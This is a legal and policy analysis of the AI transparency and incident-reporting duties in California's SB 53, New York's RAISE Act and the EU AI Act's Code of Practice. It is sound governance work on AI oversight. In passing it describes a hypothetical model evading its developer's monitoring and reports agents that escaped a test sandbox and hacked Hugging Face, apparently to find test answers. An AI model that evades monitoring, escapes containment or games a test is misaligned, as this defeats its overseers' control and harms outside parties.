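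The developer's freedom has limits. It must address all ten subjects. The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", so a page of general principles with no procedures might not qualify. Most importantly, the developer must do what its framework says, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. Safety commitments that companies used to make voluntarily are therefore now legally enforceable, as long as the company keeps them in its framework.

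The same rule rewards vagueness. If a company promises to halt a release whenever a model scores above 50 percent on a particular weapons test, anyone who sees the score can tell whether the company kept its word. A promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break. A cautious lawyer would prefer the vaguer promise, and SB 53 doesn't require the more precise one.

### Changing the framework

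A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

If a company can rewrite its framework at will, the framework constrains it only weakly. Under this rule, the company can still rewrite the framework, but it must do so publicly and give a reason. Researchers and journalists can then ask whether the reason makes sense, and whether the company loosened a safeguard shortly before releasing a model that would have failed the old test.

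But the Act sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could write that a competitor had dropped the same safeguard. The Act also does not define "material", so a developer that considers a change minor can skip the justification. Readers may not notice such a change, because the developer does not have to mark it or keep the old version online. Outsiders who want to compare versions need to save their own copies.

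A developer also has up to 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version, and the Act does not specify which version binds it in the meantime. If the new version applies immediately, a developer could weaken its safeguards, release a model under the weaker rules and publish the revised framework some weeks later. Requiring developers to publish material changes before they take effect would close this gap, perhaps with an exception for urgent security improvements.

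### The transparency report

The second public document, the transparency report, concerns a particular model. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish one before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The basic report contains seven facts:

- the developer's website;
- a way for a person to contact the developer;
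- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Readers can learn little about danger from these facts, which are roughly what a customer would expect to find on a product page. A developer with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue has to publish only these facts, though it must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

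Large frontier developers must add four summaries, which cover:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps the developer took to fulfil its framework for this model.

The summaries are the most valuable part of SB 53 for anyone who wants to know about a specific model, because readers can compare what the company did with the general promises in its framework. If a company promises in its framework to get an outside evaluation before every major release, and its report mentions no outside evaluator, the reader has found a possible violation.

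However, the developer summarises only the assessments that its own framework calls for, so a framework with few tests produces a short report. The Act sets no minimum length for a summary and does not require the developer to publish test scores, describe its methods or name its evaluators. If no third-party evaluators took part, one sentence saying so would meet the requirement to disclose their involvement. The legislature said that developers were "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures.

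Developers can put all this information in a larger document, such as the system card or model card that they often publish with a new model to report on its capabilities and safety. This saves them from writing it twice, but readers may have to search a long technical document for the few passages that the law requires.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a frontier model only when it deploys the model, which means letting an outside party use, copy or change it, or combine it with other software. A release to a few selected customers counts, but giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not. Using it only inside the company doesn't count either, so a developer can rely on a powerful model for months without publishing a report on it. Large developers send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

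Updates are another weak point. Companies change their models frequently, but only a "substantially modified" version requires a new report, and each developer defines that term in its own framework. A series of updates could make a model much more capable without any single update meeting the developer's definition.

The company can also publish the report at the same time as it releases the model. A researcher who finds a serious problem in the report can warn the public and perhaps persuade the company to fix or withdraw the model, but cannot object before release. Like the American layoff notices, the report arrives after the company has made its decision. Publishing it even a week before release would give outsiders some chance to influence that decision.

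### What developers may redact

A frontier developer may redact its published documents where this is necessary to protect one of four interests:

- its trade secrets;
- its cybersecurity;
- public safety;
- the national security of the United States.

It may also remove information in order to comply with any federal or state law.

Some redactions are clearly sensible. If a developer has tested whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing the questions along with the model's best answers could help a real attacker. Publishing a detailed plan of the company's defences could help someone steal the model. Trade secrecy is harder to defend as a ground for withholding safety information, because it protects the company's commercial position. The Act has no test for whether the public's interest in a particular fact outweighs the company's interest in keeping it secret.

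When a developer redacts something, it must explain in the published version what kind of information it removed and why. The explanation may be incomplete, because the developer owes it only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The company itself decides what to redact. SB 53 does not require an official to approve a redaction and, unlike the Freedom of Information Act, gives readers no procedure for contesting one. The Attorney General could presumably argue that an unnecessary redaction makes a document non-compliant, and the requirement to keep the original text would help preserve the evidence.

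Omission is probably a bigger problem than redaction. A developer has to explain itself only when it removes information from a document, but the law requires descriptions and summaries, which always leave things out. A company that leaves an embarrassing test result out of its summary has redacted nothing, so it has nothing to justify. The ban on materially misleading statements would still apply if the omission gave readers a false picture of the risk.

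### What New York adds

Governor Hochul objected that New York's original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The agreed amendments largely copy California's law. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same ten subjects, 30-day rule, transparency report contents, grounds for redaction and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. The extra condition that Wiley quotes is part of the definition of a critical safety incident.

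New York's law is no more specific than California's about how safe a model should be. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, but this excludes few models available over the internet. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models.

California and New York word their framework requirements slightly differently, although *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical. California's law requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A framework with one vague sentence on third-party testing might satisfy California's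 law but would be hard to defend as detailed. Developers will probably publish one framework for both states, so New York's wording could also improve what Californians read. The DFS office could use its rule-making power to explain how much detail is enough.

The largest addition is the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file with the DFS office. It identifies:

- the developer and every name under which it does business;
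- its principal place of business and each of its offices in New York;
- its major owners;
- three people whom officials can contact.

If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or who did at any time in the preceding five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the statement lists only owners of 50 percent or more. For a subsidiary of a listed technology company, this would usually mean naming the parent. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other information in the statement changes materially.

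The DFS office must maintain and publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. California has no such official register. A company missing from the list either falls outside the heavier duties or has failed to file, so outsiders will know which companies to ask about.

The Act is less clear on whether the office must publish the owners' names. It requires only a list of developers, but it also requires the publication to omit contact details, which would seem unnecessary if the list contained only company names. The Act expressly exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could therefore request a disclosure statement, and the office would need to rely on one of that law's ordinary exceptions to refuse.

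The list is the only thing the Act expressly orders the office to publish. From 2028 the office must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the Act. That report goes to the governor, legislative leaders and senior members of two committees, but the Act does not say that the office must publish it. The office could use its power to add publication requirements to cover incidents, since the Act's examples of such requirements include information about what happened after a critical safety incident.

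### The EU's public document is about training data

The AI Act gives the public much less. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models, and only one of them involves publication:

- Technical documentation, including the testing process and the results of evaluations, is for the AI Office and national authorities, which must request it.
- Information about the model's capabilities and limitations goes to companies that want to build it into their own products.
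- Providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law, but the article does not tell them to publish it.
- Providers must make a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training publicly available.

The additional duties for models with systemic risk do not require developers to publish anything either. Evaluation results would be the most useful of these documents to someone worried about a catastrophe, but the Act requires authorities to treat them as confidential.

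Providers must write the public summary on the European Commission's template, which the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". The Commission's AI Office consulted on the template in 2024 and received more than 430 responses. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the template has three parts. The first covers the provider, the model, and the types and approximate amount of training content. The second lists the sources, including public and private datasets, websites, user data and synthetic data (data generated by other AI models). For web-scraped material, the provider must name its crawlers, say when they ran and list the top 10 percent of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third part describes how the provider processed the data,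 including how it removed illegal content.

The provider must publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model by the time it places the model on the EU market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. For models already on the market in August 2025, providers may leave gaps if the information is unavailable or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must state and justify those gaps.

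The Commission designed the summary mainly to help people exercise copyright, data protection and other rights. A newspaper, for example, could use it to find out whether a developer had scraped its articles. The summary is of little use for judging catastrophic risk. A list of websites does not show whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and a statement about removing illegal content does not cover scientific papers that are legal to publish but could help someone make a weapon.

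The EU has a standard public template, which neither American state has, but uses it for information that has little to do with catastrophic risk. The template does show that regulators can specify in some detail what AI developers must disclose while allowing for trade secrets. A similar template for safety tests would be harder to write because experts still disagree about what to measure, but it could at least require every developer to name its tests and report the scores.

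### What the Code of Practice asks signatories to publish

Public information about safety under the EU rules comes mostly through the Code of Practice. The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is mainly about informing regulators and business customers. Its standard form has columns showing whether the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model should receive each item, but no column for the public. Signatories must publish contact details for requests from the AI Office and those companies, and the Code encourages them to consider disclosing more.

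The Code's main commitment to publish is in its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 10.2, signatories will publish summarised versions of their safety frameworks and Model Reports "[i]f and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place. The Code does not specify what a framework summary must contain.

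The words "if and insofar as necessary" make this commitment far weaker than the American duties. A provider could argue that the AI Office already has the complete documents, so publishing a summary is not necessary to assess or reduce any risk. The argument that publication is necessary seems better to anyone who accepts the case for disclosure, because independent researchers may notice a mistake that the company and the regulator both missed, and other developers can learn from a safeguard that works. Under the Code, its provisions are also to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. But the measure does not specify who decides what is necessary, and a provider will make at least the initial judgment itself.

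Even where publication is necessary, the Code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models. Roughly, these are models that the provider can show to be no riskier than a reference model that meets the Code's safety criteria. A provider need not publish a summary of the Model Report for such a model, and if all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its framework either. The provider must justify its use of this category in the Model Report it gives to the AI Office, but the public may see neither the report nor the justification.

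Signatories may also remove material from the published summaries to protect their safeguards and sensitive commercial information. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the measure does not require them to mark or explain what they remove. It also sets no deadline for publishing the summaries, although the Code sets precise deadlines for giving the AI Office the full versions.

The Code requires more of the underlying framework than the American laws do. A signatory must define and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its existing models have reached. This estimate could give legislators valuable warning, but a signatory could leave it out of the public summary, in which case the AI Office would be the only outside reader sure to see it.

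### Who has signed

The European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatories. In September 2026 the full list had 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Measure 10.2. Many of the other signatories are smaller companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the measure does not currently affect them.

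According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, most of the relevant providers have signed and are implementing the Code. Meta is the most prominent provider that has not signed, and no Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, has signed either. The AI Act still binds providers that have not signed, but it does not require them to publish a safety framework or a summary of their risk assessments.

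The American laws partly make up for this, because anyone in Europe can read a framework on a company's website. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, so SB 53 requires it to publish a framework if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Europeans can therefore rely on a legal right to safety information from the largest developers under California law and, soon, New York law. But for a model between the EU's threshold and the higher American one, Measure 10.2 is the only one of these rules that could lead to a public safety summary.

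| Item | Law or code | Audience | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | SB 53; RAISE Act | Public | Continuous duty for large developers; review at least yearly; material changes within 30 days, with a justification |
| Basic transparency report | SB 53; RAISE Act | Public | By deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Summaries of risk assessments, results, third-party involvement and other steps | SB 53; RAISE Act | Public | In large developers' transparency reports |
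| Disclosure statement, including ownership | RAISE Act | DFS office | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renewal every two years or after certain changes |
| List of developers that have filed | RAISE Act | Public, from the DFS office | No deadline in the Act |
| Summary of training content | AI Act, Article 53 | Public | By placement on the EU market; by 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 |
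| Technical documentation | AI Act, Article 53 | AI Office and national authorities | On request |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | AI Act, Article 53 | Companies building on the model | Under the Code, answers to further questions normally within 14 days |
| Full safety framework | Code of Practice | AI Office | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Full Model Report | Code of Practice | AI Office | By placement on the EU market; a delay of up to 15 business days is possible |
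| Summarised framework and Model Report | Code of Practice | Public, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | No deadline in the Code |

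## What do governments learn that the public does not?

Governments receive information about frontier AI that developers do not have to publish. California and, from January 2027, New York get reports of safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. California also receives warnings from employees. In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice give the AI Office their full safety frameworks and a detailed report on each of their most capable models.

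### Summaries of the risk from internal use

AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or help develop the next model. The model may have access to the company's code and computers, so a failure could do serious harm before anyone outside the company has heard of the model.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. The office's cybersecurity centre runs a web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, that links to a secure portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

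Cal OES sees only what the developer puts in the summary. The Act sets no minimum length and gives Cal OES no right to demand the full assessment. It also lets each developer decide in its own framework how often to assess internal use, so a company that plans few assessments will have little to summarise. The developer can also choose any reasonable reporting schedule. But in New York, under the State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, a developer needs the DFS office's agreement for any schedule other than a quarterly one.

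Few officials will read the summaries, because Cal OES must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know the information". SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. It is therefore unclear whether Cal OES may show a summary to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue the developer. Under New York's law, the DFS office may share summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

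California's law does not address sharing, which fits poorly with one of its main purposes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Companies design their own safety practices, and government bodies check their claims. But officials can check little from a summary, and the evidence can't inform legislation if no one is allowed to show it to legislators.

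Neither state automatically gets the unredacted version of a published safety framework. The original RAISE bill would have given New York's Attorney General access to it (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). The final law lets the DFS office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026), a clause that would hardly be necessary if the Act already required this. State officials may therefore know no more than the public about a framework's redacted passages unless they investigate.

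### California's reason for secrecy

The California Public Records Act is the state's counterpart to the federal Freedom of Information Act. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from it:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to Cal OES;
- reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- reports from covered employees under the whistleblower provisions.

When only part of a record is exempt from disclosure, a California agency must normally remove that part and release the rest. SB 53 exempts these documents entirely, so Cal OES does not have to look for passages it could safely release. But the exemption applies only to the state's records, so a developer can publish its own summary at any time, and a member of the public who reports an incident can publish that report.

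California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify such exemptions. Since 2004 it has given people a right of access to the meetings of public bodies and the writings of public officials. A law that limits this right must include findings that identify the interest being protected and show why it needs protection.

In the last section of SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged that the Act limits the public's right of access. Its only stated reason was that the three kinds of report may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not mention trade secrets or the need for companies to speak frankly to regulators.

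The reason is sensible, but it supports a narrower exemption than the one the Legislature enacted. Some of the exempt reports may contain no dangerous information. The exemption also has no end date, although the need to protect an incident response ends when the response does. Elsewhere in the Act, the Legislature found that public trust would "significantly benefit" from access to information about frontier AI capabilities as companies study their technology internally. Internal-use assessments could supply some of that information.

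The constitution also requires courts to interpret limits on access narrowly, which could help people requesting related records. SB 53 exempts reports of internal-use assessments from disclosure, but it does not mention the letter in which a developer tells Cal OES how often it will send them. A journalist could request those letters, or ask which companies have used the portal. The answer would partly make up for California's lack of a public register of large frontier developers. Cal OES might still refuse under another exemption, such as the one that applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

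### What the annual reports can reveal

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires Cal OES to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. The Attorney General must produce a similar report on warnings from covered employees.

Both offices must omit information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or that another law prohibits them from disclosing. The Attorney General must also protect employees' confidentiality. The Act does not require either office to publish its report, but it does not exempt the reports from the Public Records Act, so a citizen should at least be able to request a copy.

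Aggregation works well when there are many cases. A statewide count of hospital infections can show a trend without identifying any hospital. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and they may report very few incidents. If they report two in a year, readers will learn almost nothing from a bare total, while a detailed description could make the companies easy to guess. Cal OES could still describe what went wrong, how the developer noticed and which safeguard failed, as long as those details did not identify anyone.

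The first report may not cover one of the year's most widely discussed events, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

California's reports do not cover the internal-use summaries. If a company finds a serious weakness in its monitoring before anything goes wrong, Cal OES has no incident to count. New York's annual reports, which start in 2028, could be more informative because the DFS office must include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office could therefore describe general lessons from the summaries, though it must observe the same limits on trade secrets and security.

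### New York's exemption and its wrong reference

The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from disclosure under New York's Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law). If the DFS office sends a report to another government body, that copy is exempt too.

The exemption for internal-use assessments appears to contain a drafting mistake. It covers reports made "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The mistake was already in the bill that amended the Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), where section 1421 covers published frameworks and transparency reports. California's law puts the duty to send summaries in the same section as those public documents, so New York's drafters probably copied the exemption's structure without noticing that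 the duty had moved.

A requester could argue that the exemption, read literally, does not cover the summaries, but that argument would probably fail. The same section requires the office to let developers submit summaries "confidentially" and to restrict access to them, so a court could easily infer what the legislature meant. The office could also rely on the Freedom of Information Law's general exceptions, including the one for trade secrets. Still, the legislature should correct the reference.

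New York has written broader exemptions for other sensitive reports. When a local government reports a cyberattack to the state, the exemption covers the report and "any information contained or used in its preparation", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 711-C*. The RAISE Act's exemption lacks that phrase, so the DFS office's own analysis of a summary might be open to a public records request, at least in part, if no other exception applied.

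### Model Reports and the European right of access

The AI Office should receive much more detail than either American state does. In a Model Report, a signatory of the Code of Practice describes the model and explains why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. It also sets out the results of its risk assessments, the safeguards it has adopted and any available reports from outside evaluators.

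Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to respect the confidentiality of the information it obtains. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, public and national security, and the effectiveness of its inspections and investigations. The Act expressly applies these rules to what providers of general-purpose models submit. Article 78 also requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need and to delete it once they no longer need it.

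Even so, the EU has not exempted Model Reports as a class in the way that California has exempted internal-use summaries. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and anyone living in a member state can request documents that the Commission holds, including documents it received from companies. They need not give a reason, and the Commission normally has 15 working days to reply. Three of the grounds for refusal are especially relevant to a Model Report:

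- **Public security.** The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine it, however strong the public's interest in the document.
- **Commercial interests, including intellectual property.** The Commission must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.
- **Inspections, investigations and audits.** The same balancing test applies.

If a ground for refusal covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. It must normally consult the company before releasing a document that the company wrote, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. A requester who gets a refusal can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

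These rights may be weaker in practice than they appear, because EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume that whole categories of documents are confidential, such as the files in merger and cartel cases, without examining each one. The Commission could ask for the same treatment for Model Reports, arguing that companies must be able to trust it with their secrets.

A case about medicines gives requesters a better precedent. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld decisions by the European Medicines Agency to release test reports that two drug companies had submitted to it. The agency did not have to presume that the reports were confidential as a whole, and the companies had to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm them. But the agency wanted to release those reports, and a requester would have a harder time if the AI Office sided with the developer.

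### One finding in three legal systems

Suppose that on 2 April 2027 a large frontier developer in San Francisco finishes testing an unreleased model that its engineers use to write code. The model got around the company's monitoring software in a fifth of the trials. The company concludes that the model could therefore escape its control and contribute to a catastrophe, but nothing bad has happened outside the tests. None of the three laws requires the company to tell the public at this point.

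In California, the finding belongs in the company's next internal-use summary. If the company sent its last quarterly summary on 1 April, Cal OES may not hear about the problem until July, or until October if a six-month schedule counts as reasonable. Staff with a need to know can then read the summary, but SB 53 gives them no power to stop the company from using the model.

The company also has some control over whether the finding reaches Cal OES. The reporting duty covers only assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. A less forthcoming company might treat the same test as routine software engineering and report nothing, and Cal OES would have little chance of noticing.

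A citizen could not compel Cal OES to release the summary. She might learn of the finding if the company later deployed the model, because its transparency report would have to summarise its risk assessments. That could be many months after Cal OES had read about the finding, and the transparency report might be too general to mention the monitoring problem. If the company replaced the model without releasing it, the finding might never become public. An employee could warn the Attorney General, but that warning would also be exempt from disclosure.

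New York's RAISE Act might not cover an unreleased model that engineers used only in San Francisco, because the Act requires a link to New York. If staff in a New York office also used the model, the DFS office would receive a summary within about three months, or later if the office had agreed to a slower schedule. The office could then alert the Attorney General and other government bodies.

The citizen would again be unlikely to get the summary through a records request. New York does have a better route to publication, because the DFS office could use its rule-making power to make large developers post the main conclusions of their internal-use assessments on their websites. The exemption from the Freedom of Information Law would not obviously prevent this, since it restricts access to government records and the rule would apply to developers.

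**The European Union.** The AI Office might learn about the finding last, although it receives the most detailed reports. Under the Code of Practice, a full Model Report is due when a company places a model on the EU market, and this model is still internal. The company may already have notified the Commission that the model exists, because that duty can arise before training is complete. But that notification is about computing power and would not disclose the company's test results.

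If the company released the model in Europe in December, the AI Office should receive the Model Report by then or shortly afterwards. A citizen could request it. The Commission would probably withhold the description of how the model evaded monitoring, and it might withhold everything. The citizen would at least have a chance of getting part of the report, and of having a court review the refusal.

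The European exceptions also normally last no more than 30 years, although the Commission can extend protection for commercial interests and certain sensitive documents. By the time they expire, the AI Office may have deleted the report, since Article 78 requires it to delete data it no longer needs. The exemptions in California and New York have no time limit.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The best argument for secrecy is that some information would help people cause harm. A full account of the San Francisco test might include the exact steps the model took to get past the monitor. A thief or a disloyal employee could use those steps to get other software past it. A future model might also learn them, because developers train models on public text. A model's answers to test questions about pathogens could also help people cause harm.

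This argument applies to methods, prompts and technical details. It rarely applies to whether a company carried out an assessment or to the general conclusion it reached. Redaction can usually separate the two. But an announcement that a company has an unusually powerful model for cyberattacks could attract thieves even without technical details. In such cases officials would have reason to withhold the conclusion too, at least until the company had improved its security.

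The danger of publishing a weakness is often temporary. Once the San Francisco company has fixed its monitor, an account of the old weakness is much less useful to an attacker. Software security researchers already delay publication for this reason. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. AI developers could likewise publish a finding after a fixed period, with an extension if they had not yet been able to fix the problem. The delay would also meet the California Legislature's concern about compromising the response to an incident. It would not make instructions for building a weapon safe to publish, because those stay dangerous.

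A summary might reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trains its models, how much computing power it uses or what it plans to release. Competitors could exploit that information, and companies would invest less in research if they had to give the results away. But competitors couldn't build a better model just from knowing that another company's model had evaded monitoring. Publishing that fact might embarrass the company and drive away customers, but disclosure is meant to work partly through that kind of pressure.

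The law on toxic releases from factories shows how narrow a trade-secret exception can be. A company may withhold a chemical's exact name if the name is a trade secret, but it must still give the chemical's general category and report how much it released. It must also justify its secrecy claim to the Environmental Protection Agency, and anyone can petition the agency to reject that claim. A similar rule for AI could let a developer keep its training method secret while requiring it to disclose that a safeguard had failed.

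Companies may also be more candid with a regulator if they expect it to keep their reports confidential. If a summary is going to be published, lawyers will remove doubtful results and sentences that a future plaintiff could quote. The regulator would then learn less, and the public would get only a carefully worded summary. This is a serious concern because Cal OES depends heavily on what companies choose to put in their summaries.

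Encouraging candour is a reason to keep tentative findings, internal disagreements and early accounts of an incident confidential, but a weaker reason to hide final conclusions. Secrecy also removes only some of the pressure on companies to write cautiously, because they may fear the regulator itself. In New York, for example, the DFS office can send a summary straight to the Attorney General. For the same reason, California's unclear rules on sharing might make summaries franker, but also less useful.

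Regulators can sometimes keep reporting candid and still publish much of what they learn. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. It removes names and other identifying details, then puts reports in a public database. People keep reporting because the system protects them from blame, and other crews can learn from their mistakes. Anonymity would be much harder to preserve for a few AI developers than it is in aviation, where a huge number of reports come from many airlines.

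Publishing conclusions without methods may be the most practical reform for models that companies use internally. The San Francisco company could disclose that an unreleased model had evaded monitoring in some tests, that the company had restricted the model's access, and whether the problem remained. This would not show a thief how to defeat the monitor or a competitor how to train the model. Journalists could ask what the company had done since, and legislators would know that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

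Outsiders can't verify a conclusion if they can't see how the company reached it. A company that ran an easy test could truthfully announce that its model had passed. Someone independent would have to read the full assessment to confirm that the public version was fair. The AI Office could do this once it had a Model Report, but Cal OES could not do it from a summary.

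## When must an AI safety incident be reported?

Large developers send Cal OES internal-use summaries on a schedule, but California, New York and the EU also require developers to report certain accidents within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach, because it did not fit the state's definition of a reportable incident.

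### California's definition

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Act in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
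3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES unless it led to an injury or a catastrophe.

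The developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a company learns that thieves have copied a model's weights and plan to use them the next day to shut down a hospital's computers. The theft has not yet hurt anyone, so it is not a critical safety incident, and SB 53 does not require the company to warn the hospital or the police. Any sensible company would warn them anyway, but a reporting law should not rely on companies choosing to do so.

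Cal OES's reporting form must ask for four facts:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A developer could supply all four in a paragraph. The Act does not require the developer to explain how it noticed the incident, why its safeguards failed or what it has done since. It may amend its report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

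Members of the public can also report incidents through Cal OES's portal, so the victim of an attack by an AI model could file a report. But Cal OES must review developers' reports and only "may" review those from the public.

### Faster deadlines in New York and Europe

The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did.

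Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely taken place. Legislative leaders negotiated a shorter deadline and a "reasonable belief" standard before she signed the bill, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The standard may matter more than the deadline. A developer in California could investigate for weeks and argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident, whereas in New York it would have to report while still investigating.

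New York also has California's 24-hour rule. According to Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer that has told the police must still report to the DFS office within 72 hours.

Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead, if it is at least roughly as strict. New York would still receive a copy of each report that the federal rule required. California's Act does not require a copy, so Cal OES could stop learning about incidents if Congress or a federal agency created such a rule.

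In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition covers incidents that lead to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

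The European definition is much broader than the American one. If a chatbot contributed to one user's death, that could be a serious incident in Europe, but it probably wouldn't be a critical safety incident in California unless the developer had lost control of the chatbot.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), gives a signatory two to 15 days to send an initial report, depending on the harm. The AI Act itself sets no number of days. The period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company must describe the chain of events, the harm, the victims and its response. It must later add a root-cause analysis, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed.

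| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| Certainty needed | Developer has discovered an incident | Reasonable belief is enough | Reasonable suspicion is enough |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | No separate deadline |
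| Content | Four facts | The same four facts | Seven items at first, nine in the final report |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days of resolution |

### Did the Hugging Face breach qualify?

At the time of the breach, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. It ran the models in a sandbox, a test environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently without being told to. They seem to have been looking for the answers to the test.

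In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compare the breach with California's four definitions and rule out three because the harm was too small.

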